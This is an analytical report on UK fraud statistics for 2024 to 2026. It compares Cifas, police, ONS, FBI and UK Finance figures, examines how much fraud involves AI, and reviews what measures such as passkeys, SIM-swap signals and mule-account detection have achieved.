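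Payments Industry Intelligence's *AI-driven fraud surge exposes new front in UK scams battle* similarly cites data from the banking trade body UK Finance when it reports that criminals used AI to "supercharge" investment and romance scams in the first half of 2025. The data measure confirmed frauds, which rose 17% to more than 2 million, and losses, which rose 3% to £629 million. UK Finance's head of economic crime, Ben Donaldson, was more careful about AI's role, saying that it was "almost impossible for victims to know if AI was involved" and that the evidence of its involvement was anecdotal.

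### How many victims named AI?

The City of London Police run Report Fraud, the fraud reporting service for victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. According to the force's first annual assessment of those reports (City of London Police, 2026), victims identified AI as a factor in 193 reports in the financial year 2024-25 and 956 in 2025-26, an increase of 395%. Losses in these AI-related reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

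Investment fraud was the largest category. Victims commonly described AI-generated videos in which a trusted public figure seemed to recommend an investment. One victim saw a video of a celebrity on social media, put money into a platform that showed healthy profits, and was encouraged to invest more. Other victims reported cloned voices, manipulated images, fake websites and chatbots.

The share of fraud reports that involved AI depends on which total you divide by. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives 299,046 fraud offences reported to Action Fraud, the predecessor of Report Fraud, in 2024-25. The figures for 2025-26 are less straightforward because the police changed systems in December 2025, which led the ONS (2026) to leave recorded fraud out of its July 2026 crime bulletin. The next bulletin covers the year to June 2026, which ends three months after the period of the AI count.

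Both ONS figures leave out computer misuse, such as hacking, and reports that the police keep as information without recording a crime. The AI count may include some of these. *Summary of Action Fraud public complaints data* (Humphreys, 2025) gives a wider total of 147,481 reports of all kinds for April to June 2025, or about 590,000 a year at that rate.

| Reports naming AI | Compared with | Share |
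| --- | --- | --- |
| 193 in 2024-25 | 299,046 fraud offences in the same year | 0.06% |
| 956 in 2025-26 | 348,944 fraud offences in the year to June 2026 | 0.27% |
| 956 in 2025-26 | about 590,000 reports of all kinds, at the rate of April to June 2025 | 0.16% |

Reports rarely mention AI, even for investment fraud, where victims have the most chance of noticing it. According to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026), 34,673 people reported investment fraud in 2025 and lost £879.8 million. Even if all 956 reports naming AI were about investment fraud, they would make up less than 3% of these reports and about 1% of the losses.

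The average loss in reports that mentioned AI was about £10,000, compared with more than £25,000 for investment fraud as a whole. The reports that mentioned AI also include other kinds of fraud, which usually involve smaller losses and would lower the average. People who suspect a video is fake may also stop paying sooner.

The £1.2 million that victims linked to AI in 2024-25 was less than 0.05% of the £2.6 billion in total reported losses given in a presentation by Report Fraud (2026). According to the same presentation, "90% of fraud has online element with growing prevalence of AI". The 90% is the share of fraud with an online element, not the share involving AI.

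Reports naming AI rose by 763 between the two financial years. Reported fraud offences rose by about 50,000 between 2024-25 and the year to June 2026, so the extra AI reports amount to less than 2% of the increase.

### What victims can't see

The Office for National Statistics found that victims had no contact with the offender in 79% of the fraud incidents that people described to the official crime survey in the year to March 2025. For bank and credit account fraud, the figure was 90%. These victims never received a message or call that they could have recognised as AI. For example, a woman might learn from a debt collector that someone took out a loan in her name. The lender may have received a generated payslip and a deepfake selfie, but she has seen neither, so she has no reason to mention AI if she reports the fraud.

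Even victims who have contact with a fraudster can't always tell whether AI was used. A well-written text from a fake delivery company looks the same whether a person or a language model wrote it. AI is easiest to spot when its output is poor, as in a video where the lips don't match the words, so victims should become less likely to notice it as the technology improves.

This makes the police count nearly useless as an upper limit. If victims recognised and reported AI in one in ten of the frauds that used it, AI was involved in about 2.7% of reported fraud offences in 2025-26, and if they did so in one in a hundred, about 27%. No study has measured how often British victims recognise AI, and either figure seems possible.

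The police count also covers a different set of frauds from Cifas's database. It works best for scams that deceive the victim, such as bogus investments. Most NFD cases are identity frauds and takeovers, where the criminal mainly has to deceive a firm. The firm sees the forged document or hears the cloned voice, but its filing doesn't show which tools the fraudster used.

### What could inflate the count

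Victims can also blame AI wrongly. A criminal can make a fake celebrity endorsement by editing an old interview with ordinary software, and a viewer who has read about deepfakes may assume the video is one. The victim of the celebrity video in the police assessment noticed nothing odd about it and later found warnings suggesting it was AI-generated.

The City of London Police also describe reports in which victims believed that criminals had cloned a voice to get past telephone banking security. Victims normally wouldn't have been on those calls, so unless the bank told them what was on the recording, they were inferring the cloning from the theft. An impostor who knew the right answers and was about the right age might not have needed a cloned voice.

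The fivefold increase is even harder to interpret than the level. Criminals may have used AI five times as often, but the same increase would appear if AI use stayed constant and victims recognised it in 5% of cases instead of 1%. The police and banks repeatedly warned about deepfakes during those two years, and more people had tried AI tools themselves. The move to Report Fraud in December 2025 may also have contributed, since the Office for National Statistics attributes some of the recent growth in recorded offences to the improved reporting system.

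Some of the increase is probably real. The National Assessment Centre lists investment fraud among the crimes in which organised groups already use AI-generated videos and websites, which matches what the victims described. I expect the count of 956 to miss far more AI cases than it wrongly includes, because a victim has to notice something to blame AI by mistake, and most victims notice nothing. So 956 is a reasonable minimum estimate of reported frauds involving AI, though the true number could be lower.

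### What the FBI counted

American figures are larger. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) began to label complaints that mention AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives 22,364 such complaints out of 1,008,597, or 2.2%. They account for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%.

The share of complaints linked to AI is at least eight times as high in America as in Britain. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, though American victims may also face more AI. The City of London Police count reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor. The FBI counts complaints whose information "contains a reference to" AI. Someone who lost $20,000 on a bogus "AI trading bot" would qualify, even if the bot was just a phrase on a website and the criminals used no AI. Investment scams account for 71% of the losses under the FBI's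 label, so such cases could greatly affect the American figures.

The share varies widely between types of crime. The FBI's breakdown covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, but the pattern is clear:

| Type of complaint | All complaints | Mentioning AI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
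| Identity theft | 31,675 | 460 | 1.5% |
| SIM swap | 971 | 14 | 1.4% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

Phishing has the lowest share in the table, although experiments support this use of AI better than any other, and the National Assessment Centre considers it highly likely that language models are helping phishing grow. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, also depends on convincing text and is near the bottom. Investment scams, which use celebrity videos, are at the top. People seem to mention AI when they can see or hear it, so the table is a better guide to how visible AI is than to how often criminals use it.

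The FBI categories closest to Cifas's main ones are identity theft and SIM swaps, and about 1.5% of victims in each mentioned AI. Applying that percentage to Cifas's 242,003 identity frauds would give around 3,500 cases. But that would estimate how many British victims might mention AI if the FBI asked them, not how many of the frauds involved AI.

The FBI argues that its figure for investment scam losses involving AI is too low. Reports that mention AI account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams, and the FBI concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't support it, because the gap would be the same if scams using AI caused only 7% of the losses and victims recognised AI every time.

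Complainants aged 17 or under mentioned AI in 2.7% of cases, compared with 1.6% for those aged 60 or over. Young people may mention AI more often because they are quicker to recognise it, but they also report different crimes, most often extortion. The FBI had no AI label in 2023 or 2024, so its figures can't yet show a trend.

### Did false identities become rarer, or harder to catch?

"False identity" filings fell by 35% in the first half of 2026, mainly in banking and telecoms according to Infosecurity Magazine, while Cifas was reporting growing concern about synthetic identities. If AI made it easier to invent people, you would expect firms to catch more of them.

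The two could both be true if the fakes got better and firms missed more of them. Suppose that firms caught 60 out of every 100 false identities in early 2025. If criminals made the same number of attempts a year later, a 35% fall in filings would mean that firms caught only 39 out of every 100. If criminals made 50% more attempts, firms would have caught only 26 out of every 100. So if synthetic identities were multiplying, detection must have got much worse within a year, in two sectors with a lot of experience of fraud.

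That isn't impossible, but it should leave traces. A fraudster who gets an invented customer past the checks still has to make money from the account, for example by borrowing and disappearing or by passing on stolen funds. Some of those accounts would later be recorded as misuse of facility, because the bank would take the invented person for a genuine customer. Misuse filings fell by about 7,000 in the same six months. This is only weak evidence against the idea, since this kind of fraud can take a long time to surface and may then look like an ordinary bad debt.

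The other possibility, that criminals used fewer false identities, fits more of the other figures. Impersonation at the victim's real address rose 12%. Identity fraud against plastic cards rose by a third, and a stolen identity with a good credit history is much more useful for getting a credit card than an invented one with no history. Identity fraud involving bank accounts fell by 7%, which would explain a small part of the drop in false identities. Criminals also have little reason to invent people when so many real people's details are available from data breaches.

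Members may also have started filing similar cases under a different reason, as probably happened with money mules after Cifas introduced the new label. A few large firms could easily cause a 35% drop in one year by changing how they file cases. Cifas hasn't published the number of false identity cases behind the percentage.

A shift towards real identities or a change in labelling seems more likely than a collapse in detection, though detection could also have declined somewhat.

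#### Experian's different picture

Experian's data for 2025 seem to show the opposite. More than half of the identity fraud cases were in the "other" category, which Experian calls largely synthetic, while impersonation at the victim's current address, once the largest category, had dropped to 41%. But the "other" category is too vague to prove much, and Cifas's fall came only in 2026.

False identity documents were the primary reason in 3.8% of Experian's identity fraud cases. Document-based lies by genuine applicants made up 6.2% of first-party cases, mostly in mortgage applications. Together these cases account for about 4.5% of all confirmed fraud in the data, which is the largest share that could have been filed mainly because of AI-made documents. Total AI use could be higher, because forged documents could also have supported cases that firms filed under other reasons.

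Experian interprets the low figure differently, writing that the fall in false documents should surprise few people in the industry because criminals now use AI to make high-quality forgeries and can choose from more than 360,000 document templates online. This may be right, but it is hard to test because AI could explain a rise in detected forgeries as well as a fall, by producing more forgeries rather than better ones. Criminals can also fill in a template with an ordinary image editor, without using AI. Experian sells fraud detection and recommends more spending on it in the same article.

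One figure in Experian's data better supports the idea that firms are missing fakes. Firms had confirmed only 37% of the cases they recorded, and the other 63% remained suspicions. Experian thinks some fraud teams may be putting efficiency ahead of thorough investigation. If a team refuses a doubtful application without investigating it, nobody finds out whether the applicant existed, and the case may never meet Cifas's standard of proof. False identity filings could therefore fall even if the fakes had not improved.

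### What a sound measure would record

Firms are in a better position than victims to count AI, because they often still have the document, the selfie video or the recording of the call. Cifas could add a field for AI alongside the existing filing reason. The FBI's system works roughly like this, since its AI label sits on top of the crime type and doesn't replace it. But a simple yes or no would put a scammer who asked a chatbot to correct his spelling in the same category as one who faked a live video of someone's face. The field would need more detail:

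| What to record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| What the AI produced | A payslip |
| Whom it was meant to deceive | The lender |
| How the firm knows | An analyst examined the original file |
| Whether the deception worked | No, the lender refused the loan |

It would also need separate entries for "examined, no sign of AI" and "not examined". Without them, a firm that never checked for AI would appear to have no AI fraud, and the national figure would rise whenever another firm bought detection software.

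Examining all 444,000 cases would be expensive, but a random sample would be enough. Suppose Cifas randomly selected 500 identity fraud cases with documents attached and had the same team examine every one. If 60 contained AI-generated documents, the estimate would be 12%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Repeating this each year with the same definition would give better evidence of how much fraud involves AI-generated documents than intelligence reports do.

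Cifas could measure the examiners' error rates by testing them on documents of known origin, then correct for those errors. Suppose the examiners catch 80% of AI-generated documents and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. If the true share of AI-generated documents is *p*, they will flag 0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) of the sample. If they flagged 12%, the true share would be about 9%. The correction matters most when AI is rare. If they flagged 5% of the sample, all of those flags could be false alarms.

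A sample of filed cases omits the forgeries that nobody caught. Firms could estimate how many they miss by submitting test applications with fake documents and counting how many were accepted. They could also check whether the customers existed for accounts that defaulted soon after opening. Repeating both checks would show whether the next fall in false identity filings meant fewer fakes or weaker detection.

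None of this would establish how much fraud AI causes, because a forger who uses an image generator might otherwise have used a PDF editor. To estimate AI's effect, researchers could compare lenders that read the chip in a passport, which an image generator can't forge, with similar lenders that accept a photograph of the page. If AI forgery is adding to fraud, identity fraud should grow faster at the lenders that accept photographs. The researchers would have to check that criminals hadn't just moved there from the lenders that read chips, because that would widen the gap without increasing total fraud.

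## How do the 444,000 cases compare with other measures of UK fraud?

The official household survey and the banks each count roughly ten times as many frauds as the National Fraud Database (NFD). Both also showed a rise of about 11% for 2025, but mainly in the misuse of bank and card details, which Cifas members seldom report to the NFD. The costs that press reports give alongside the 444,000 cases come from separate estimates, which cover other years and other kinds of fraud.

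### Four ways to count fraud

The Crime Survey for England and Wales (CSEW) asks a sample of people aged 16 and over about crimes they experienced in the past year, whether or not they told the police. The survey and police figures below come from the October 2026 bulletin of the Office for National Statistics, and the bank figures come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

| Who counts | What they count | Area | Period | Figure | Main blind spot |
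| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cifas members (NFD) | Actual and attempted frauds that meet a standard of proof | UK | 2025 | 444,993 | Fraud at firms outside Cifas |
| Office for National Statistics (CSEW) | Frauds that people describe to interviewers | England and Wales | Year to June 2026 | 4.5 million | Fraud against businesses and public bodies |
| Police (Report Fraud) | Offences that victims report directly | England and Wales | Year to June 2026 | 348,944 | Victims who don't report |
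| Banks and card companies (UK Finance) | Cards or accounts that suffered a loss | UK | 2025 | 4,062,198 | Failed attempts, and scams that victims never mention to their bank |

Victims reported about one fraud to the police for every 13 in the survey. The survey's response rate was 48% in the year to March 2026, much lower than in the past, although the ONS found that this had little effect on the reliability of the estimates.

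A company is the target in most NFD cases, so a survey of businesses is in some ways a closer comparison than a survey of households. The Economic Crime Survey 2024, which the Home Office cites in its fraud strategy, estimated that UK businesses with more than one employee experienced 6.04 million frauds in a year, nearly 14 for every NFD case in 2025. These frauds affected about 389,000 businesses. Cifas has fewer than 800 members, so nearly all of those businesses were outside the database.

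The strategy also says fraud made up 45% of crime in the CSEW in the year to September 2025, with over 4 million offences. Crowdfund Insider reported this as 45% of all *recorded* crime, but recorded crime is a separate measure that covers offences logged by the police. The survey's total leaves out shoplifting and other crimes against businesses, as well as sexual offences, domestic abuse, stalking and harassment. In the latest release, fraud was about 46% of that total.

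Police figures for fraud also include many NFD cases. Cifas refers cases to Report Fraud, and the ONS counted 405,990 offences from these referrals in the year to June 2026. Cifas members filed about 448,000 NFD cases in the same period, so around nine in ten probably entered the crime statistics. Adding the NFD total to recorded fraud would therefore count most of these cases twice. UK Finance also passed on about 1 million reports that year, but the police use those as information and don't record them as crimes.

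### Where would a stolen card appear?

Suppose a criminal gets a woman's card details from a data breach and uses them to buy trainers online for £132, the average loss in this type of fraud in 2025. She spots the payment, phones her bank and gets her money back. UK Finance counts this as one case because it counts every card with a confirmed loss, even if the bank later recovers the money. If the criminal had used two of her cards, UK Finance would count two cases.

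The survey counts the fraud only if the victim is in the sample and remembers it, and the sample excludes anyone living in a student hall. Report Fraud counts it directly only if she tells the police, which she has little reason to do once she has her refund.

The NFD probably has no record of this fraud, because the criminal didn't open an account in her name or take over her existing one. Banks and card companies recorded 3.2 million frauds like this in 2025. Cifas members filed only 78,387 account takeovers of all kinds that year, so they clearly don't file most payments made with stolen card details.

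Small changes to this example affect which measures count the fraud. If the bank blocks the payment, UK Finance counts no case but can add £132 to its total for prevented fraud. If the payment is for £8 and nobody notices it, none of the four measures includes it. If the criminal also takes control of her card account, changes the address and orders a replacement card, the bank may file the case with Cifas as an account takeover. The fraud could then appear in all four measures, and twice in the police figures if she reports it and Cifas refers the bank's case.

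### Did the other measures rise in 2025?

All of them did. The earlier Report Fraud figure in the table is calculated from the 15% rise that the ONS gives.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFD cases | about 421,000 (2024) | 444,993 (2025) | +6% |
| CSEW frauds | 4.1 million (year to June 2025) | 4.5 million (year to June 2026) | +11% |
| Bank and card fraud cases | 3.68 million (2024) | 4.06 million (2025) | +11% |
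| Bank and card fraud losses | £1.23 billion (2024) | £1.28 billion (2025) | +4% |
| Direct reports to police | about 303,000 (year to June 2025) | 348,944 (year to June 2026) | +15% |

The survey covers a longer period than its dates suggest, because interviewers ask about the twelve months before each interview. The survey for the year to September 2025 reaches back to October 2023. If interviews take place at an even pace, only about a quarter of the time it covers falls in 2025, compared with about three quarters for the survey for the year to June 2026.

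The September survey was the one available in March 2026, when the Home Office published its strategy and Cifas announced its record. The title of Fraud Intelligence's *Fraud levels stable overall but bank and credit card offences up* (2026) summarises that survey. The later survey is a much better match for the NFD's 2025 figures and shows a rise.

Cifas's increase came from misuse of facility, which rose by 43%, but the other two measures rose because of different frauds. Payments made remotely with stolen card details accounted for 95% of the increase in the banks' cases, and the survey's rise came from bank and credit account fraud.

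Money mules mainly handle bank transfers, so the bank data give a rough idea of how much their activity grew. Frauds involving transfers, whether made by the victim or the criminal, rose by about 8% in both number and value. In scams where the victim made the transfer, the number of separate payments rose by 21%, perhaps because victims paid in more instalments. Both increases are well below the 43% rise in misuse filings, which is another reason to think that much of that rise came from better reporting.

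#### Was 2025 a record year for fraud?

The 444,000 cases were a record for NFD filings, and the number of bank and card cases was also the highest since comparable totals began in 2020. The amount of money stolen was not a record, because losses were higher in 2021, at £1.31 billion. The survey can't show whether fraud reached a record, because it has no estimates for the years to March 2021 and March 2022, when the pandemic stopped face-to-face interviews. Its latest figure is 34% above that for the year to March 2017.

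The record number of NFD cases is also partly due to a much larger membership. An old edition of Cifas' *Fraudscape* gives 276,993 cases from just over 245 organisations in 2014. By 2025 the number of members had roughly tripled, while cases had risen by 61%, so comparing case totals over a decade is a poor way to measure changes in crime.

Fraud seems to have grown faster a year earlier. NFD filings rose by 13% in 2024, and bank and card cases rose by 24%. The Office for National Statistics survey for the year to March 2025, which mostly covers fraud in 2023 and 2024, showed a 31% rise.

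By contrast, reports to the police through Action Fraud fell from over 326,000 in 2023 to over 318,000 in 2024, according to KPMG's *Fraud Barometer 2024* (2025). The ONS says the 15% rise since then is partly due to the new reporting system, and it doesn't consider recorded fraud a reliable guide to trends.

In the first half of 2026 the measures diverged. NFD filings reached a record for those months, but Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment, fell by 17% to 1.64 million cases. Scams in which the victim makes the payment rose by 25% to 138,345. Together, that is a fall of about 15% in cases, even though losses rose by 8%. (UK Finance seems to have revised its 2025 figures, because £659.5 million is only 5% above the £629 million it first published.)

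### What do the banks' figures show about identity fraud and takeover?

Losses from card identity theft fell from £61.5 million to £54.0 million in 2025. UK Finance uses "card identity theft" to mean both opening a card account in someone else's name and taking over an existing one.

| Card identity theft with a loss | 2024 cases | 2025 cases | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New account in someone else's name | 24,407 | 21,141 | −13% |
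| Takeover of an existing account | 90,919 | 82,030 | −10% |
| Total | 115,326 | 103,171 | −11% |

The first row supports Cifas's figures, which show that identity fraud involving plastic cards fell by 7% to 87,818 cases. Cifas's number is four times as high as UK Finance's, probably in large part because its members report applications they refuse, while UK Finance counts only cases that involve a loss.

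Dividing the number of cases with a loss by the number of filings gives a rough success rate for criminals of 26% in 2024 and 24% in 2025. If AI-made documents and faces were getting many more applications past card companies, this rate should have risen. The comparison is imperfect because the two organisations have different members, and neither count includes cases where a lender mistakes an invented customer for an ordinary bad debtor.

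In the second row, UK Finance's count of 82,030 card takeovers is higher than Cifas's total for all products. Credit cards can't have accounted for more than about 23,500 of Cifas's cases, because they were the smallest of the three products that made up about 90% of its takeovers in 2025. UK Finance includes debit cards and may define takeover more broadly, but card companies probably also leave many takeovers out of the NFD.

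AI-cloned voices could help criminals pose as a victim's bank or the police, yet UK Finance recorded a 23% fall in these scams in 2025, to 6,016 cases. Scams in which a criminal poses as a company's boss fell from 277 to 197. Losses through telephone banking more than halved, to £7.9 million, which UK Finance attributes partly to fewer people using telephone banking and partly to software that recognises customers' voices.

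Losses to investment scams rose 40% to a record £221.5 million, and romance scams also reached a record. That fits what victims told the police about fake celebrity videos. But investment scams can go on for years before the victim notices, so many of those that banks confirmed in 2025 had started earlier.

### What does the £2.4 billion of prevented fraud mean?

Cifas says its members prevented £2.4 billion in fraud losses in 2025, a 14% rise according to Business and Industry. Cifas' *Five Year Strategy 25-30* puts the 2024 figure at £2.1 billion, or £196 for every £1 of membership fees. The 2023 figure was an estimated £1.8 billion, according to Cifas' *National Fraud Database* web page.

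Cifas doesn't appear to have published how members work this out. The total comes to about £5,400 for each case filed in 2025. That would be a plausible loan or credit limit, but nobody can observe what a criminal would have stolen. The *Fraud Prevention Savings Framework*, the government's guide for public bodies, says the value of preventing fraud has been difficult to quantify.

Suppose a criminal applies to five lenders for a card with a £5,000 limit, and all five refuse. If each lender reports the full limit, their reports add up to £25,000 of prevented fraud. But the criminal might have stopped after getting two cards, or spent only £3,000 on each before the lender froze it. Some lenders might also have refused him without Cifas's data, in which case their savings are weak evidence of what membership is worth.

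UK Finance's separate prevention figure, £1.68 billion in 2025, covers only unauthorised fraud. Many large banks belong to both organisations, so the two totals may overlap, and adding them together would be a mistake.

### Does fraud cost £14.4 billion or £219 billion?

The two estimates differ by a factor of 15, mostly because of what they assume about businesses.

| Figure | What it covers | Area and period |
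| --- | --- | --- |
| £1.28 billion | Money stolen through bank and card payments, before refunds | UK, 2025 |
| £14.4 billion | Economic and social cost of fraud against individuals and businesses | England and Wales, 2023-24 |
| £219 billion | Possible losses of businesses, public bodies and individuals | UK, 2023 edition |

The Home Office's £14.4 billion figure comes from *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026). Estimates of this kind normally include costs such as harm to victims and police time as well as the stolen money. The summary of the government's fraud strategy presents the figure as the cost to "our economy", but a later passage describes it as a minimum for England and Wales.

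Cifas's £219 billion figure comes from the *Annual Fraud Indicator 2023*, by the accountancy firm Crowe, the law firm Peters & Peters and the University of Portsmouth. It says losses "could be" that high, with £157.8 billion in the private sector and £50.2 billion in the public sector. The remaining £11 billion or so would be lost by individuals and everyone else.

Crowdfund Insider wrote that the £219 billion includes £81 billion for the public sector, but that £81 billion doesn't match the Indicator. It may come from a different estimate that also counts error, since Cifas's strategy cites a National Audit Office page on fraud and error alongside the Indicator. Error includes honest mistakes, such as a benefit claimant filling in a form wrongly.

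The two main estimates differ partly because the Home Office's leaves out fraud against the public sector. But taking the public sector out of the £219 billion still leaves about £169 billion, nearly 12 times the Home Office's figure. Adding Scotland and Northern Ireland to the Home Office's figure wouldn't close much of that gap. The Indicator's £11 billion for individuals and others is less than the Home Office's total, so the disagreement is mainly over the £157.8 billion for businesses.

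Researchers usually reach figures of this size by taking the share of spending lost to fraud in organisations that have measured it and applying it to a whole sector. Nobody has found that much fraud in company accounts. If businesses spent £3 trillion a year, a 5% loss rate would mean £150 billion of fraud and a 1% rate would mean £30 billion. Changing the rate by half a percentage point would change the total by £15 billion, more than the Home Office estimate.

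Neither estimate is based on the number of NFD cases, though the press reports them alongside that number. Dividing £219 billion by 444,000 would give an implausible loss of about £490,000 per case.

In October 2026 Cifas, now a partner in the research with Crowe and the University of Portsmouth, announced a new edition of the Indicator, which puts the cost of fraud at £220 billion. That is less than 1% higher than the 2023 estimate, whereas NFD cases rose by 19% and bank and card cases by 37% between 2023 and 2025. The Indicator is therefore little help in judging whether fraud is growing.

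## What is being done to reduce these frauds, and does it work?

Banks, phone companies and police stop a lot of fraud, but they have rarely measured whether a particular defence reduces it or just moves it elsewhere. An independent review found that a rule making banks refund scam victims cut losses in its first year. Most other evidence is counts of blocked texts, closed accounts and arrests. Criminals also adapt. For example, the Home Office says they used SIM swaps to get around two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a texted code.

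### What had the government delivered by December 2026?

The government published its Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029 in March 2026. It commits over £250 million. That is roughly £80 million a year, about 6% of what criminals stole through bank and card payments in 2025. *Stop! What should organisations Think of the new UK Fraud Strategy?*, an article by the law firm CMS, describes the strategy as much wider than the previous one.

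The largest new project is the £31 million Online Crime Centre, where police, intelligence agencies, banks, phone companies and technology firms share data. Suppose a bank learns that three customers lost money on the same fake shopping site. A phone company may know which numbers sent the link, and a social media company may know which accounts advertised the site. Together, they can take down the site, block the numbers and remove the accounts.

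The centre launched in April. In a speech on 3 December, the fraud minister credited its data sharing with the removal of 50,000 fraudulent accounts and 5,000 websites, but said the centre was "still developing" (Hanson, 2026, *Economic Crime Plan launched*). The National Crime Agency expects it to be fully operational in 2027-28 (*NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*).

It is hard to tell how much fraud these removals prevented, because a criminal can replace a closed account in minutes. The numbers also depend heavily on what an organisation counts. The National Crime Agency's *NCA hosts international law enforcement and tech industry crackdown on fraud* reports that an operation in October with Meta, Microsoft, Google and others removed 3.7 million profiles and accounts, 74 times the Online Crime Centre's figure, and led to almost 30 arrests.

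| Plan in the strategy | Position by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Online Crime Centre | Open, but not fully operational |
| Global Fraud Summit in Vienna | Took place in March, with more than 115 countries |
| Call for evidence on data sharing | Closed on 18 May |
| Oversight of phone companies' anti-fraud charter | First-year figures published in November |
| Duties on large platforms to tackle fraudulent adverts | Due in 2027 |

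The Home Office also planned a 2026 trial of an AI tool for the City of London Police and the National Crime Agency. The tool would check websites for signs of fraud and help investigators request the removal of suspicious sites. This could save investigators time on each site, but criminals can also use AI to build replacements.

### Stopping data theft and phishing

Police can close the markets where criminals buy stolen details. They took down Genesis Market, which held over 80 million stolen logins and digital fingerprints from more than two million victims. Banks can also cancel stolen cards before criminals use them. UK Finance returned almost 2.8 million compromised card numbers to card issuers in 2025. Cancelling a card is less effective if a criminal has already added it to a digital wallet, and the National Crime Agency has issued an alert to help banks detect this.

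Phone companies blocked more than a billion scam calls and messages in the year after they signed a new anti-fraud charter, according to the Home Office (2026). Virgin Media O2 says its AI blocks 3 million scam calls a week. VodafoneThree, working with banks, blocked two million fraudulent text messages with a new security process, according to Hale (2026).

These figures could rise because the filters improved or because criminals sent more messages. A blocked text costs the sender very little. When spam filters arrived, criminals reworded their texts and switched to other message formats. VodafoneThree's fraud director, Rachel Andrews, said criminals were increasingly using social media, where a phone company's filter can't stop them.

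Cifas recorded more than 15,000 cases in 2026 of criminals posing as mobile providers, up 85%, with estimated losses of over £32 million. Filters that blocked a billion calls and messages didn't stop this fraud from growing, though it might have grown even faster without them.

Catching the people who send scam texts may do more lasting damage than blocking the texts, because gangs then have to replace their equipment and stolen data. In one trial, investigators combined location data with customers' reports of scam texts to find people running SIM farms, which use many SIM cards to send texts in bulk. The trial led to four arrests, shut down one farm and recovered more than a million compromised card details.

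### Checking applications

A lender can catch an impostor by searching other firms' fraud records or checking the applicant's documents and face. The strategy also encourages firms to use certified digital identity services. Such a service might read the chip in a customer's passport and check their face once, then confirm their identity whenever they open an account. The lender then doesn't have to judge whether an emailed photo of a passport is genuine.

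This would make forged documents less useful, but it wouldn't stop people from selling their own identities. A criminal who fooled the identity service once might be able to reuse the result at several lenders, so the first check would have to be very good.

In a foreword to UK Finance's annual report, the fraud detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say criminals are already trying to get around face checks with "selfie injections", which feed an image or video directly into the checking software instead of using the phone's camera. The companies sell defences against these attacks and give no figure for how often the attacks succeed. In January 2026 the government held a challenge to test ways of detecting deepfakes, including fake documents and audio.

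Losses from card identity theft fell in 2025, and Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026) adds that total fraud losses on UK cards were below the £620.6 million lost in 2019. These figures don't suggest that application checks are collapsing. Better checks may have helped, but some criminals may have moved from cards to bank transfers.

### Protecting the login

Two-factor login protects customers who reuse passwords, because a criminal with a leaked password still needs a one-time code. Criminals responded by tricking people into reading out their codes and by taking over their phone numbers. The codes still help, because criminals can try a million leaked passwords automatically but have to trick each customer or phone company separately.

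The government's National Cyber Security Centre is promoting passkeys to replace passwords and codes. A passkey is a pair of linked digital keys. The customer keeps the private key, usually on a phone or in a password manager, and the website has only the public key. When the customer logs in, the website sends random data, the customer's device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

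Each passkey works only with the real website's address, so it won't work if the customer clicks a link to a fake bank site, and there is no password or code to type in. A criminal who steals the public key from the bank can't log in with it, and a SIM swap doesn't give him the private key.

Companies that add passkeys but keep weak account recovery checks will still have account takeovers. For example, if a shop lets anyone who receives a text reset the account, a criminal who takes over the customer's phone number can get in without the passkey.

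Open Banking (2026), the body that oversees a system for paying directly from bank accounts, reports that payments approved in a banking app have lower fraud rates than those approved in a web browser, although fraud in apps is growing faster. This is indirect evidence on login security, and the app itself may not explain the whole difference, since people who use apps may differ from those who use browsers. Most of the reported fraud consists of scams in which victims approve the payment themselves, which login security can't prevent.

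### Protecting the phone number

The strategy identifies SIM swapping as a problem, but the main measures in its telecoms chapter target scam calls, scam texts and anonymous numbers. The Home Office wants a central record of who owns each UK number and tougher checks on who can get one. Neither would necessarily stop a criminal from persuading a phone company that he is an existing customer.

Banks can reduce the damage by getting information from phone companies. UK Finance describes a service called Scams Signal, which sends banks real-time signals from mobile networks. For example, if a bank knew that a customer's number had moved to a new SIM an hour earlier, it could stop texting codes to that number and check with the customer another way. This could stop the criminal from emptying the account, though it wouldn't prevent the SIM swap.

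Phone companies also share details of SIMs they have blocked for fraud. Criminals use these SIMs to receive the codes needed to open social media and messaging accounts, and the accounts often stay open after the phone company blocks the number. Members of Stop Scams UK, a group of phone, technology and financial companies, can now look for accounts linked to the blocked numbers and close them.

The National Crime Agency used this approach after police on the Thai border seized a box of UK SIM cards bound for scam compounds. The agency traced the cards' serial numbers to UK suppliers so that phone companies could share the numbers. It doesn't say how many accounts other companies closed as a result.

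Cifas members filed two to three times as many SIM swap cases in the first half of 2026 as in an average six months of 2024. The new measures may have prevented some cases, but they haven't brought filings back down to their 2024 level.

### Stopping money at the mule account

A bank can freeze stolen money if it spots the mule quickly, but it usually sees only one step in the chain of mule accounts. That step may look ordinary even when the whole chain would look suspicious.

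The National Crime Agency's Data Fusion project combines data from eight major banks with police data to find such connections. Since July 2025 it has sent more than 50 intelligence reports to banks, which can use them to tighten their controls. The agency hasn't published how much fraud the reports prevented.

UK Finance says its intelligence work disrupted 12,438 money mules in 2025. That is about 6% of the more than 225,000 people firms identified as mules in 2024, although banks close many mule accounts without its help. It has also taught more than 33,000 pupils about the risks of muling, but does not report whether they were less likely to become mules.

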